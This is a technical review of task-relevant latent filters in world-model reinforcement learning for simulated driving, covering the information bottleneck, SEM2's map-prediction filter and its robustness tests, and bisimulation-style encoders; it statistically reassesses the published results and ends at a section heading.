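The reconstruction loss covers both the image and the reward. ŷ holds information that evolves independently of the car's actions, and ẑ holds information that doesn't affect the reward. If either can account for a feature, storing it there adds less to the training loss than storing it elsewhere.

Not every split includes such a charge. Jha, Lukas and colleagues (2026), in *CausalDreamer*, re-encode the latent state v of an existing world model into four groups, one for each combination of controllable and relevant:

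loss = ‖Q(z) − v‖² + 0.1 · reward loss

The network Q recovers v from all four groups together, and the reward loss uses only the two relevant groups. Neither term penalises background information in those two groups, much as SEM2's map loss doesn't penalise information about clouds.

### The information bottleneck

A more general principle lies behind these methods. Tishby, Pereira and Bialek (1999), in *The information bottleneck method*, looked for the shortest code T for a signal X that preserves as much information as possible about another signal Y. In symbols, the code minimises

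I(T; X) − β · I(T; Y)

I is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about the other. The first term penalizes keeping information about the image, and the second rewards keeping information about the target, such as the correct steering. β sets the weight of the second term.

Suppose an image shows whether the road bends left or right (1 bit) and which of eight cloud patterns is in the sky (3 bits), and only the bend matters for driving.

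| What the code keeps | I(T; X) | I(T; Y) | Total with β = 2 | Total with β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bend and clouds | 4 | 1 | 2 | 3.5 |
| Bend only | 1 | 1 | −1 | 0.5 |
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With β = 2, the best code keeps only the bend, but with β = 0.5, compression is weighted so heavily that the best code discards the bend too.

*Emergence of Invariance and Disentanglement in Deep Representations* (2017) proves a limit on how much clutter can remain. If n is clutter and the code keeps everything the image reveals about the target, then

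I(T; n) ≤ I(T; X) − I(X; Y)

In the example, a code that keeps all 4 bits can contain up to 4 − 1 = 3 bits of information about clouds, and the 1-bit code can contain none. Compression therefore forces the clutter out, which the map loss can't do by itself.

*RePo* (Zhu, Gadipudi and colleagues, 2023) applies this principle to a world model. It maximises the latent state's information about rewards and limits its information about images. Mutual information is hard to compute, so *RePo* penalises the KL divergence between the distributions of the latent state before and after the new image arrives. A television in the background keeps producing images that the model can't predict, and the penalty falls if the latent state omits them. A steadily drifting cloud adds little to the penalty because the model can predict it.

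### A filter can keep noise that was absent in training

All of these signals depend on the training data, so a filter can pass every test on that data and still fail later, as a small example shows.

Two channels carry a target s, which has a variance of 1. Channel 1 is x₁ = s. Channel 2 is x₂ = s + n, where n is noise that is always zero in training. The filter estimates s as a weighted sum:

ŝ = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂

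During training both channels equal s, so ŝ = (w₁ + w₂)s. Any two weights that sum to 1 fit the data perfectly, including (1, 0), (0.5, 0.5) and (0, 1). Gradient descent, the usual training method, adjusts the weights in small steps that reduce the error. If both weights start at zero, it changes them equally because the channels are identical, and it ends at (0.5, 0.5), the solution with the smallest sum of squared weights.

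Now noise with a variance of 1 appears in channel 2. The estimate becomes s + 0.5n, and its error variance is 0.5² = 0.25. The weights (1, 0) would have had no error, but neither the training data nor the information bottleneck favoured them, because in training every pair of weights that sums to 1 produces the same code, with the same information about the images and the target.

If the noise is present during training with variance σ², the expected squared error is

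(w₁ + w₂ − 1)² + w₂²σ²

The only solution with zero error is now (1, 0). Training drives the noisy channel's weight to zero without any special filtering loss.

How often the noise occurs in training also matters. Developers commonly add a small penalty on large weights, for example 0.01 times the sum of their squares. If noise with a variance of 1 appears in every training example, the noisy channel ends up with a weight of about 0.01. If it appears in only 1% of them, the weight is about 0.33, and the error variance when the noise appears is 0.11. A few foggy drives in a large dataset may therefore not be enough to teach the filter to suppress the noise from fog.

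Tests of filtering depend on the noise in the same way. Luo and colleagues define a denoising factor:

DF = (D_different − D_same) / (D_different + D_same)

D_same is the average distance between the encodings of two images with the same s but different noise, and D_different is the average distance between the encodings of two randomly chosen images. A perfect filter scores 1. Unlike raw latent sensitivity, the score doesn't change when the latent state is rescaled. In the two-channel example, the weights (0.5, 0.5) score 1 on the training data. When the noise appears, they score 0.38 if s and n are normally distributed.

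Real filters have this weakness too. Zhu and colleagues report that their encoder handles the distractors it was trained on but not large changes in appearance, and propose adapting it to each new environment. Luo and colleagues tested seven methods, and all of them struggled with still backgrounds that weren't used in training.

### Noise on the road itself

A filter can discard a cloud because the cloud is in a different part of the image from the road. Noise, blur and darkness affect the lane markings too, so the filter can't remove the affected pixels without losing the markings.

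In the two-channel example, this corresponds to noise in both channels. If each has independent noise with a variance of 1, the best weights that sum to 1 are (0.5, 0.5), and they leave an error variance of 0.5. Since neither channel is clean, the only way to reduce the error further is to combine more measurements. A hundred such channels would reduce the variance to 0.01. This works for electronic noise, which varies from pixel to pixel, but much less well for blur or darkness, which affect neighbouring pixels in the same way.

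According to the *CF-JEPA* paper, its split should handle irrelevant background pixels or noise, but not something that directly interferes with the task, such as an object blocking the view.

Many tests of latent filters leave the task-relevant part of the image uncorrupted. In the image-based tests by Luo and colleagues, the noise or video fills only the background, and the simulator draws the robot on top of it. A filter can do well in these tests by learning which pixels belong to the robot. The results are good evidence that filters can ignore background distractions such as billboards and scenery, but weak evidence that they can handle the corruptions that RobustE2E and RoboDriveBench apply to the whole image.

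### Fog can hide what the filter needs

Dense fog breaks the block assumption because an empty crossing and a crossing with a hidden pedestrian can produce the same image. No encoder can tell them apart. Information theory states this as the data processing inequality, which *To Compress or Not to Compress* (2023) gives as

I(T; Y) ≤ I(X; Y)

The code T can't contain more information about the target than the image did.

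Suppose that when fog hides a crossing, a pedestrian is there 2% of the time. The best estimate from a foggy image alone is therefore 2%, whereas a clear image of an empty crossing puts the chance close to zero. A filter that removed the fog perfectly would return the same latent state in both cases, and the policy would drive at the same speed. To slow down in fog, the policy needs information about how poor the view is, so the amount of fog is relevant even though it looks like clutter.

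Memory can help if the pedestrian was visible a moment earlier. *Learning a Fast Mixing Exogenous Block MDP using a Single Trajectory* describes an extension of the model in which a short history of images, rather than a single image, must identify the state. A short history doesn't help if the pedestrian was hidden the whole time. Zhang and colleagues encode several consecutive images together and leave hidden information to future work.

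### Rain can become relevant

If simulated rain leaves the tyres' grip unchanged, a filter that discards it is correct by all four training signals. On a real road, wet tyres grip less, so the next state depends on the rain:

p(s′ | s, a, rain) ≠ p(s′ | s, a)

The exogenous block model excludes this case. *Guaranteed Discovery of Control-Endogenous Latent States with Multi-Step Inverse Models* (2022) notes that the model allows no interaction between the noise and the controlled state, a stricter condition than in an earlier model of exogenous noise.

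Discarding information about rain can have serious consequences, because a car needs more distance to stop on a wet road. The braking distance is v² / (2μg), where v is the speed, μ the coefficient of friction between tyre and road, and g the acceleration due to gravity. At 72 km/h (20 m/s), a car needs about 25 metres to stop if μ is 0.8, a plausible value for a dry road, and about 41 metres if rain lowers μ to 0.5. A policy whose filter has discarded this information would start braking at the same point in both cases.

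A latent filter can also fail when the task changes. Zhang and colleagues prove that an ideal bisimulation encoder keeps everything that affects the training reward now or later, so it also works for a new reward that depends on the same things. It may not work for other rewards, and they note that features learned for walking won't suit a robot that has to pick up objects. Their highway-driving reward counts progress, collisions and steering, but has no term for traffic lights. An encoder trained with it might therefore discard information about traffic lights that the car would need in a city.

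### An attacker can search through the filter

Most learned filters are differentiable, so an attacker with access to the network can calculate how a small change to each pixel would affect the filtered state and, through it, the steering. The attacker can use this to search for the worst-case change with the filter in place. If the filter ignores clouds, it blocks changes to them, but it still has to respond to lane markings, so the attacker can alter the pixels that resemble lane markings.

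Filtering can make such an attack more effective. In the two-channel example, an attacker's change to the channels with a total size of at most ε can shift the estimate by up to ε · √(w₁² + w₂²). This maximum is 0.71ε with the unfiltered weights (0.5, 0.5). It rises to ε with the weights (1, 0), which ignore the noisy channel, because the estimate then depends entirely on the other channel.

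## Does a filter trained to predict a map of the scene make driving more robust?

A filter trained to predict a map of the scene helped a simulated car drive better, but it is unclear whether it made the car more robust. The most direct evidence comes from SEM2, a system by Gao and colleagues. In hard rain, with noise added to the camera image, SEM2's return did not fall, while a similar policy without a filter lost 13% of its return. The researchers trained each version only three times, so a gap of this size could be due to chance. The car also had a lidar, which the noise did not affect.

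### The predecessor: a map without a filter

SEM2 grew out of a policy that draws a map but has no filter. In *Interpretable End-to-end Urban Autonomous Driving with Latent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Li and Tomizuka (2020) gave this policy a front camera and a lidar in CARLA. They turned the lidar data into a bird's-eye picture, with coloured cells where the laser hit something and a blue line for the planned route. A network compressed the camera image and the lidar picture into a latent state of 288 numbers. Decoders used that state to reconstruct both pictures and to draw a map of the lanes, the route, the car and the other road users.

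The policy received the whole latent state, so the map did not restrict what could affect the steering. Its main purpose was to let people check what the network had registered. In one collision, the other car was missing from the map. In another, a car was partly in the policy's lane, but the map showed that car entirely in its own lane. Chen and colleagues suggest that this happened because nearly all the cars in the training data kept to their lanes.

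Over 10,000 frames, the average pixel error of the map was 0.032 on a scale from 0 to 1, but small objects barely affect this average. The map has 64 × 64 pixels in three colour channels, so leaving out a car that covers 20 pixels in one channel adds only 20 / 12,288, or 0.0016, to the error. SEM2's training loss also adds up errors over a whole map, so it too penalises the filter only slightly for leaving out a distant car or a pedestrian.

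### How SEM2 filters the latent state

Gao and colleagues placed a filter between the latent state and the policy. The rest of their world model follows DreamerV2, a later version of Dreamer. Every 0.1 seconds, SEM2 goes through these steps:

| Step | Formula |
|---|---|
| Update the memory | h_t = f(h_{t−1}, z_{t−1}, a_{t−1}) |
| Add what the new sensor data reveal | z_t ~ q(z_t \| h_t, o_t) |
| Filter the latent state | s_t ~ S(s_t \| h_t, z_t) |
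| Predict the map and the reward | m_t ~ p(m_t \| s_t), r_t ~ p(r_t \| s_t) |
| Choose an action | a_t ~ π(a_t \| s_t) |

Here o is the camera and lidar data, and a is the action. The symbol ~ means the network samples from a probability distribution. The latent state consists of the memory h and the new information z. The filter turns both into the filtered state s, which is the policy's only input.

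The filter is a small network with two layers of 1,024 units. Its input and output each contain 2,048 numbers for the memory, plus 32 variables with 32 possible values each for the new information. Because the output is as large as the input, its size doesn't force the filter to discard clouds or buildings.

Training minimises the sum of four terms:

loss = −ln p(o | h, z) − ln p(m | s) − ln p(r | s) + β · KL[q(z | h, o) ‖ p(z | h)]

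The first term, the image loss, applies to the unfiltered state, which therefore still has to retain information about the clouds. The map loss and the reward loss apply to the filtered state. In the 2024 version of the paper, the filtered state is also trained to predict numbers describing the car's own state.

The last term is Dreamer's KL penalty, which discourages storing unpredictable details in z. It acts on the unfiltered state, so, like the map loss, it does not penalize the filter for passing on clutter.

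SEM2 also computes the next memory state, h, from the unfiltered h and z, so a noisy image can disturb the memory, and the filter then has to remove the effects from later frames too. In imagined drives, the world model likewise predicts unfiltered states and filters each one before the policy receives it.

The policy learns from imagined drives of eight steps, or 0.8 seconds. A second network, the critic, estimates the future return v(s) from the filtered state. Training adjusts the policy to increase

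V_t = r_t + γ · [(1 − λ) · v(s_{t+1}) + λ · V_{t+1}]

with γ = 0.99 and λ = 0.95, plus a small bonus for varied actions. The high λ gives most of the weight to the rewards along the imagined drive and less to the critic's estimates on the way. The world model and the filter stay fixed during this stage, so the policy can't ask the filter for information that the map and the reward did not require.

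SEM2 also changes how training data are sampled, separately from the filter. Ordinary driving data contain few accidents, so Gao and colleagues saved the last 64 steps before each collision or lane departure in separate stores. As the policy's success rate rose, they drew more of the training data from these stores, up to 50%. They also tested SEM2 without this extra accident data. Comparing that version, labeled "filter alone" below, with DreamerV2 shows the effect of the filter.

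### Better driving on clean images

All training took place in one CARLA town at clear noon and lasted 300,000 steps, or about eight hours of simulated driving. In this comparison, DreamerV2 also had a map predictor, but its policy received the unfiltered latent state. The table shows results from 100 drives on random stretches of road, averaged over repeated runs.

| Policy | Success (%) | Collision (%) | Left the lane (%) | Average distance (m) |
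|---|---|---|---|---|
| DreamerV2 | 51.0 | 29.0 | 19.3 | 209.1 |
| Filter alone | 64.7 | 26.3 | 8.0 | 234.4 |
| Full SEM2 | 79.7 | 14.3 | 5.3 | 243.5 |

The filter more than halved the number of lane departures but hardly changed the collision rate. Adding the extra accident data then cut it from 26.3% to 14.3%. This pattern makes sense if the map loss mainly teaches the filter about lanes, which cover much more of the map than other cars do. SAC, a reinforcement-learning method without a world model, succeeded in only 18.0% of its drives.

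Gao and colleagues trained DreamerV2 with and without its map predictor and found little difference in return. Training the model to predict a map was therefore not enough by itself, and performance improved only when the policy received the filtered state. However, they ran this comparison in clear weather at noon, so it doesn't show which component matters in rain or noise.

The filter version also has two more layers than DreamerV2 between the latent state and the policy, and the map predictor test doesn't rule out that these layers would have helped without any map.

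### The test in rain and noise

To test robustness, Gao and colleagues changed the weather to hard rain at noon or a wet sunset, and in both cases added salt-and-pepper noise, which turns pixels black or white at random, with a probability of 0.1. Neither these weather conditions nor the noise appeared in training. The table shows the average return and the change from clear noon.

| Policy | Clear noon, no noise | Hard rain and noise | Wet sunset and noise |
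|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | 534.9 ± 122.3 | 436.8 ± 95.1 (−18.3%) | 461.1 ± 105.5 (−13.8%) |
| DreamerV2 | 1655.9 ± 314.8 | 1435.1 ± 255.0 (−13.3%) | 1390.4 ± 338.6 (−16.0%) |
| Filter alone | 2017.1 ± 127.1 | 2081.1 ± 176.4 (+3.2%) | 2098.2 ± 163.5 (+4.0%) |
| Full SEM2 | 2719.1 ± 158.4 | 2757.6 ± 156.0 (+1.4%) | 2775.9 ± 120.2 (+2.1%) |

The paper reports increases of 3.9% and 4.9% for the filter alone, but the increases calculated from its returns are 3.2% and 4.0%. Noise shouldn't make a car drive better, so these small gains are probably random variation around zero.

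The return mostly reflects how far the car drove. The reward includes the car's speed in metres per second at every 0.1-second step, so each metre driven adds 10 points. A collision subtracts 200 points, equivalent to 20 metres of driving, and also ends the drive, so the car can't gain any more. DreamerV2's loss of 221 points in hard rain is equivalent to about 22 metres, but it could have come from slower driving, more crashes or wandering within the lane. The robustness results include no collision rates, so they can't show whether the filter prevented accidents.

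The test also combined rain and sunset, which alter the light and the look of the road, with salt-and-pepper noise, which disturbs single pixels. A filter might cope with one kind of change and not the other. The test used only one noise level, so it doesn't show whether SEM2's performance would drop gradually or suddenly as the noise got stronger.

Gao and colleagues presented an earlier version of the paper, *SEM2* (2022), at a NeurIPS workshop. It tested the policies without added noise in five unfamiliar kinds of weather, from a wet sunset to hard rain. DreamerV2's average return ranged from 1,064 to 1,313, and the filter-alone version's ranged from 1,602 to 1,701. DreamerV2's return was thus 19% lower in its worst weather than in its best, compared with 6% for the filter-alone version.

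That fits the claim that the filter reduces the effect of the weather. But the 95% confidence intervals for DreamerV2 were between ±143 and ±264 points, so a large part of its variation may have been random. The table has no figure for clear noon, the training weather, so the size of the drop from it is unknown. The later paper can't fill this gap, because the reward formula, the lidar and the length of the imagined drives had changed by then.

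### What the heatmaps can show

Gao and colleagues also recorded each network's latent state at clear noon, then in rain or at sunset with noise, and displayed the absolute differences as heatmaps. One column is for DreamerV2's unfiltered state and the other is for SEM2's filtered state.

Differences in brightness between the heatmaps are hard to interpret because the heatmaps come from two separately trained networks. The paper also scales the memory values to between 0 and 1 for display, so a few extreme values can compress all the others into a narrow range.

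Measuring the same disturbance just before and just after SEM2's filter would be a more informative comparison. The denoising factor that Luo and colleagues defined would suit this, because it also measures whether different driving situations still produce different states.

### The lidar may explain the result

SEM2's policy uses a lidar as well as a camera, and the noise the paper describes affects only the camera. A policy that relied mainly on the lidar would lose little performance when 10% of the camera's pixels turned black or white, so it would look robust to camera noise even if it had not learned to handle it.

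Training a filter to predict a map could well encourage it to pass on mostly lidar information. The lidar image and the map both show the scene from above, so a car appears in roughly the same place in each. Predicting the map from the camera is harder because the network has to work out how far away each object is. DreamerV2's policy, by contrast, would still receive all the camera detail needed to reconstruct the image, including any changes caused by noise.

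This explanation would also account for how SEM2's filter could resist camera noise despite being trained without noise. In the two-channel example, such training does not push a filter to suppress noise. But if predicting the map had led SEM2's filter to rely more on the lidar than on the camera, camera noise would affect it less.

In that case the filter would be partly responsible for the robustness, since it would have selected the more reliable sensor. But the result would not apply to a car with only cameras, and it could reverse in conditions that disturb the lidar more than the camera.

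The lidar image in Chen and colleagues' system also shows the planned route as a blue line. Gao and colleagues don't say whether theirs does. If it does, the policy could tell where to go, and roughly where the road is, from a noise-free input.

The paper does not state which sensor inputs DreamerV2 received, but it says that SEM2 and DreamerV2 used the same parameters, which suggests that both had the lidar. If DreamerV2 had only the camera, the comparison would be unfair and the filter might have contributed nothing.

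Replacing the camera image with a black one would be a simple check. If SEM2 still drove well, its robustness to noise would come mostly from the lidar. Training both policies on camera images alone would be a better test, though it would take longer.

### Could the difference be chance?

In hard rain, DreamerV2's return changed by 1435.1 − 1655.9 = −220.8 points, and the filter-alone version's by 2081.1 − 2017.1 = +64.0. The difference between these changes is 284.8 points. Whether that is a lot depends on its standard error, which is the typical size of the error that chance would produce. If the ± figures are standard deviations over n independent results,

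standard error = √[(314.8² + 255.0² + 127.1² + 176.4²) / n]

The paper doesn't define the ± in this table. It reports averages over three trials, each usually with 30 drives, so the sample size could be 3 or 90. The ± could also be a 95% confidence interval, which the 2022 version used.

| If the ± figures are | Standard error (points) | Difference in standard errors |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviations over 3 trials | 265 | 1.1 |
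| 95% confidence intervals from 3 trials | 107 | 2.7 |
| Standard deviations over 90 drives | 48 | 5.9 |

With only three trials per version, a difference needs to be about 2.5 standard errors to pass the conventional test of significance. This one would fail on the first reading, barely pass on the second and pass easily on the third.

Other numbers in the paper support the first reading. The graphs of return show standard deviations over three trials. In the table of driving results, full SEM2 left 0.3% ± 0.5% of drives incomplete. Three trials of 100 drives each, with 0, 0 and 1 incomplete, would give exactly these figures, so the table almost certainly reports the spread over trials.

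The spread over single drives should also be larger than the printed figures. Full SEM2's ±158 at clear noon is 6% of its return, but about a fifth of its drives on random roads failed, and a drive that ends early has a much lower return. If a fifth of the drives ended halfway with half the return, the standard deviation would be 22% of the average return even if all the other drives were identical.

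The most likely figure is therefore 1.1 standard errors, too little to rule out chance. On the same reading, the figure for the wet-sunset test is 1.2 standard errors. That result adds little independent support because both tests use the same trained networks and the same clear-noon returns.

The calculation may be too pessimistic, since it treats each network's returns in clear weather and in rain as unrelated. A network that drives well in clear weather probably also drives well in rain, so comparing the two returns within each trial would cancel much of the variation between networks. That comparison requires the results of individual trials, which the paper doesn't list.

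The results may also be biased in the other direction. Gao and colleagues saved each network every 20,000 steps and used the saved copies with the highest average returns for their driving tests. If they also took the clear-noon figures from the evaluations used to select those copies, luck would have inflated the figures. Returns would then tend to fall in any later test, even without rain. The effect would be larger for DreamerV2, whose returns varied more.

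There is stronger evidence that the filter-alone version drove better than DreamerV2 in the rain. Its return was 646 points higher, or 3.6 standard errors on the three-trial reading. It also led by 361 points at clear noon, so part of its lead in the rain reflects better driving in general. It would still be the better choice of the two policies.

### Weaker brakes

Rain affects more than the image, so Gao and colleagues also reduced the car's braking power in the test with hard rain and noise. The table shows the average return at each level.

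| Policy | 100% braking | 90% | 80% | 70% | Change from 100% to 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | 436.5 | 473.6 | 482.2 | 501.1 | +14.8% |
| DreamerV2 | 1435.1 | 1444.9 | 1386.5 | 1384.5 | −3.5% |
| Filter alone | 2081.1 | 2046.4 | 1858.2 | 1790.5 | −14.0% |
| Full SEM2 | 2757.6 | 2729.8 | 2681.4 | 2700.9 | −2.1% |

The version with only the filter lost four times the share of its return that DreamerV2 lost. Gao and colleagues attribute this to poor control of the distance to the car ahead and conclude that the filter doesn't inherently protect against changes in how the car responds. They credit the extra accident data for full SEM2's small loss, because a policy trained on near-collisions keeps a safer distance.

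The filter-alone version lost 240 points more than DreamerV2, but this difference could also be due to chance, since it is about one standard error on the three-trial reading. SAC's improvement with weaker brakes is another reason for caution, because it is as large in percentage terms as the filter's loss and has no obvious cause. SAC often didn't get very far, though, and weaker brakes may have kept it moving.

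A map of where the cars are could not have shown the policy that the brakes had changed, because the scene looks the same whether they work at 70% or 100%. *Vehicle Dynamics Embedded World Models for Autonomous Driving* (2025) deals with such changes by modelling the car's own motion separately from the traffic. When the car's properties change, a program calculates which command would bring the altered car to the position and speed that the original command would have produced before the change. This requires knowing the new properties, and it can't help if the altered car can't brake hard enough.

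### The map labels come from the simulator

Training SEM2 uses privileged information. The filter learns to predict the true map, and the reward depends on data such as the distance to the car ahead and to the centre of the lane. Once trained, SEM2 drives without any of this.

DreamerV2 also had a map predictor, so the privileged map doesn't make the comparison with it unfair. On real roads, though, developers would have to build the maps from other sensors or human labelling, and errors in those maps would train the filter to discard things that matter. If the labels often missed cyclists, for example, the map loss would penalise the network for putting a real cyclist on the map.

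### Has anyone repeated the test?

Nobody appears to have published an independent replication of SEM2's noise test. The survey *World Models for Autonomous Driving* (2024) describes SEM2's improvement over DreamerV2 but only reports the original result. *Vehicle Dynamics Embedded World Models for Autonomous Driving* cites SEM2 and compares its own method with SAC, DreamerV3 and two others, but not with SEM2.

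Related work on robot arms is encouraging. *Mask World Model* (2026) trains a world model to predict future masks (labels for the objects in an image) instead of future camera images. After training, the robot uses only ordinary camera images. The method outperformed methods that predict full images, both in simulation and on a real robot. But picking up objects on a table is very different from driving in rain, and the paper did not test SEM2's filter.

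*Dreaming Across Towns* (Khanzada and Kwon, 2026) reports the closest experiment in driving. It trained policies in two CARLA towns and tested them in two others, with one front camera, no traffic and unchanging weather. The method adds a branch to a DreamerV3-style world model. The branch is trained to predict a pretrained image network's summary of future images and to remove information about which training town the car is in. The method succeeded in 36.6% of drives in one new town and 85.6% in the other, the highest averages among the main methods compared.

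The weather never changed, so these figures don't measure robustness to noise or rain. The policy in their main method also receives the ordinary latent state, and the branch is used only to improve training. A policy may therefore benefit from such training without having its input filtered.

The design of the study is more useful here than its results. Khanzada and Kwon trained one version with the extra layers but none of the extra losses, to check whether the layers alone made a difference. Another version sent the output of those layers to the policy, again without the losses. They trained every version five times and calculated confidence intervals over the five training runs, not single drives. The SEM2 study lacks these controls.

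### An experiment that would isolate the filter

A fair test of SEM2's filter would compare four policies trained on the same amount of clean driving, with only a camera as input. All four would learn to predict the map, so that they had the same privileged information.

| Policy | What the policy receives | What the comparison with the previous row would reveal |
|---|---|---|
| No filter | The latent state | – |
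| Extra layers | The latent state after two more layers, trained only to choose good actions | Whether a larger network is enough |
| Reward filter | The latent state after two layers trained to predict the reward | Whether predicting the reward removes clutter |
| Map filter | The latent state after two layers trained to predict the reward and the map | Whether the map adds anything |

In the first three policies, the map predictor would work from the unfiltered latent state, as it does in DreamerV2.

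The researchers would then test rain alone, noise alone, and both together, with the noise at several strengths. They would measure collisions and lane departures as well as return. They would also run the policies on black images to check that they need the camera at all.

Three training runs per policy would be too few. Researchers would need about 20 runs of each policy for an 80% chance of a statistically significant result, assuming that the true difference is 285 points and that returns vary as much as they did in the SEM2 study, with the ± figures read as standard deviations over trials. They could use fewer runs if they compared each network's return in noise with its own return on clean images.

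## What do other learned filters show?

Four filters trained without map labels did better than rival methods on a simulated highway, but their developers report no highway test in weather or light absent from training. There is more evidence from simulated robot control. In the largest such study, the loss function that defines many of these filters added little by itself.

### One highway, four filters

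All four driving tests use a task that Zhang and colleagues built in CARLA to test their bisimulation filter, deep bisimulation for control (DBC). The car has to get as far as it can along a figure-of-eight highway with 20 other vehicles. A drive lasts at most 1,000 steps of 0.05 seconds, or 50 seconds. Five roof cameras give a 300-degree view of only 84 × 420 pixels. The reward at each step is

r = metres of progress − 0.0001 × collision impulse − |steering|

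where steering runs from −1 to 1. The last term is large. A car at 20 metres per second earns 1 point per step for progress, and holding the steering at 0.1 costs a tenth of that. A policy can therefore raise its return by steering more calmly, without driving any further.

The distractions are clouds, shadows, the sun's position, changing weather, and the colours and types of other vehicles. They vary between and during drives, in both training and testing.

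The later filters differ from DBC mainly in what they learn to predict or compare. *Learning Generalizable Representations for Reinforcement Learning via Adaptive Meta-Learner of Behavioral Similarities* (Chen and Pan, 2022) introduced AMBS, which has one encoder for rewards and another for what happens next. AMBS measures the distance between two latent states with small learned networks instead of DBC's fixed formula.

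*Sequential Action-Induced Invariant Representation for Reinforcement Learning* (Liang, Chen and Liu, 2023) introduces SAR, whose encoder learns to predict the next several actions of the current policy. The encoder will learn to represent a truck ahead once the policy brakes for trucks, but it can also learn to represent clouds if the policy reacts to them.

In *Self-Predictive Dynamics for Generalization of Vision-based Reinforcement Learning*, Kim, Ha and Kim (2025) made a slightly altered and a heavily altered version of each training image, for example by changing its colours. Their encoder (SPD) learns to give both versions similar latent states, to infer which action led from one image to the next, and to predict the next latent state.

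SAR and SPD both use actions to find the relevant parts of an image, which is harder in a car than in the robot tasks. Liang and colleagues assume that distractions move independently of the actions, which holds when a fixed background video plays behind a robot. But steering a car shifts the whole view sideways, including the clouds and buildings, so the skyline also indicates which way the car turned.

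### How far the cars drove

The DBC and SAR papers report driving results. All the other methods in the table build on SAC, a reinforcement-learning method. DeepMDP trains an encoder to predict the reward and the next latent state, CRESP predicts sequences of rewards, and DrQ and CURL use altered training images.

| Test | Method | Average distance (m) | Success (%) | Average steering (%) | Crash intensity |
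|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DBC | SAC | 123.2 | 12 | 16.6 | 4,604 |
| DBC | DeepMDP | 106.7 | 17 | 10.4 | 1,958 |
| DBC | DBC | 179.0 | 24 | 7.3 | 2,673 |
| SAR | CRESP | 115.7 | 8 | 15.5 | 3,898 |
| SAR | DrQ | 158.1 | 21 | 12.0 | 3,313 |
| SAR | CURL | 172.5 | 14 | 9.8 | 4,311 |
| SAR | SAR | 219.4 | 30 | 7.9 | 4,023 |

The two tests' success rates are not comparable. Liang and colleagues counted drives that lasted all 1,000 steps, while Zhang and colleagues label their success rate "100m". If that means covering 100 metres, 76% of DBC's drives ended sooner, and the other 24% must have averaged at least 429 metres to bring the overall average to 179. Those longer drives would account for more than half of the total distance.

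DBC drove 45% further than SAC. Zhang and colleagues trained each method three times. They give a standard error of 11.4 metres for DBC, but they calculated it over 100 drives, so it may understate the variation between training runs.

SAR also had three training runs. Its lead over CURL is 46.9 metres, or about 5.9 standard errors if the published ± figures are standard deviations over the runs, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. However, the figures are the best scores each method reached, which tend to overstate the performance of methods whose results fluctuate.

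The SAR car crashed harder than the DrQ car. Liang and colleagues suggest that the other cars avoided some crashes because they didn't get as far. This is consistent with the crash intensity per metre driven, which was 18 for SAR, 21 for DrQ and 25 for CURL.

The only results for AMBS and SPD are training curves. Chen and Pan show AMBS ahead of DBC and the other methods, but don't state how many times they trained each one for the driving test. When they doubled the traffic to 40 vehicles, AMBS learned slightly more slowly and DBC struggled. Kim and colleagues trained each method three times. SPD learned fastest and ended with the best performance, but SODA, an earlier method based on altered images, was close behind. They compared SPD only with methods from 2018 to 2021, and neither AMBS nor SAR was among them.

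DBC's published result has also been hard to reproduce. Liang and colleagues left DBC out of their driving test because its public code did not match the published performance. On their six robot-control tasks, DBC averaged 111 points out of 1,000, while the other four methods averaged between 374 and 507.

In the other three results, part of each filter's lead might come from altered training images. AMBS crops its images at random, SAR also alters images before encoding them, and SPD depends on such changes throughout. Chen and Pan checked this for AMBS, but only on two robot tasks. AMBS without cropping still beat DBC on both, and the complete AMBS beat a version of DBC with cropping.

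### Does the latent state ignore the weather?

A longer drive doesn't prove that the encoder has learned to ignore clouds. Zhang and colleagues plotted the latent states with t-SNE, which maps long vectors to points on a plane and tries to keep similar vectors close together. Images with an obstacle on the right lie near one another, whether the obstacle is a dark wall, a bright car or a truck. So do scenes of open highway under different skies. These are selected examples, and t-SNE distorts distances, so the plot can't measure how much weather information the latent states retain.

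Kim and colleagues collected 50 images at each of three places in CARLA, varying the weather, light and vehicles. They calculated the average distance between latent states from the same place, then divided it by SPD's average.

| Place | CURL | SODA | PAD | SPD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highway | 2.38 | 1.74 | 1.83 | 1.00 |
| Town | 3.86 | 2.43 | 2.47 | 1.00 |
| Bridge | 1.57 | 1.25 | 1.41 | 1.00 |

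SPD's latent states varied least at all three places, but these distances don't show whether the encoder still separates situations that call for different actions.

The denoising factor of Luo and colleagues measures both. It is the average distance between different situations minus the average distance between versions of the same situation, divided by the sum of the two. A value of 0.5 means that randomly paired situations are, on average, three times as far apart as two versions of the same situation. For example, if encoder A has a same-situation distance of 1 and a different-situation distance of 2, and encoder B has distances of 2 and 10, A looks twice as good by same-situation distance alone. But B has a denoising factor of 0.67 and A only 0.33, because B separates different situations much better relative to the noise.

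None of the four driving tests includes this factor, but researchers could calculate it because CARLA can render the same traffic scene in sunshine and in rain.

Chen and Pan instead measure how closely the distance between latent states matches its training target. AMBS had a smaller error than DBC, so it fit the target better, but the target is itself an estimate and may still depend on the background.

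### Unfamiliar backgrounds in robot control

The developers did test unfamiliar distractions in the DeepMind Control Suite, a set of simulated robot tasks such as making a two-legged walker walk. The robot stays the same while the background changes. Many of the background videos show car journeys, because the researchers took clips labelled "driving car" from a public video collection, but the task is still to move the robot.

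Zhang and colleagues trained DBC with coloured circles drifting behind the robot, then tested it with natural video. It performed almost as well as a version trained on the video itself. Liang and colleagues trained with two videos and tested with 30 others. Scores typically fell by 10% to 30%, and SAR had the smallest relative drop on most tasks.

Kim and colleagues published scores for nine tasks with the circles used in training and with unfamiliar video. Averaged over the tasks, they are:

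| Method | Circles, as in training | Unfamiliar video | Relative drop (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | 191 | 103 | 46 |
| DrQ | 297 | 255 | 14 |
| CURL | 574 | 436 | 24 |
| SODA | 473 | 405 | 14 |
| PAD | 414 | 407 | 2 |
| SPD | 669 | 598 | 11 |

SPD scored highest with both backgrounds, but PAD had the smallest drop. Unlike the others, PAD keeps adapting its encoder during the test.

When parts of SPD were removed, the variant that only made the two altered versions of an image look alike scored lowest. Adding the task of inferring the action improved the score greatly, and predicting the next latent state improved it further. Among the heavy image changes, passing the image through a layer of random weights, which distorts its colours and textures, seemed to help most.

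These results are better evidence of robustness than the highway tests, since the test backgrounds were new. These tests are still easier than bad weather on a road, because the video never covers the robot.

### A study of 370 configurations

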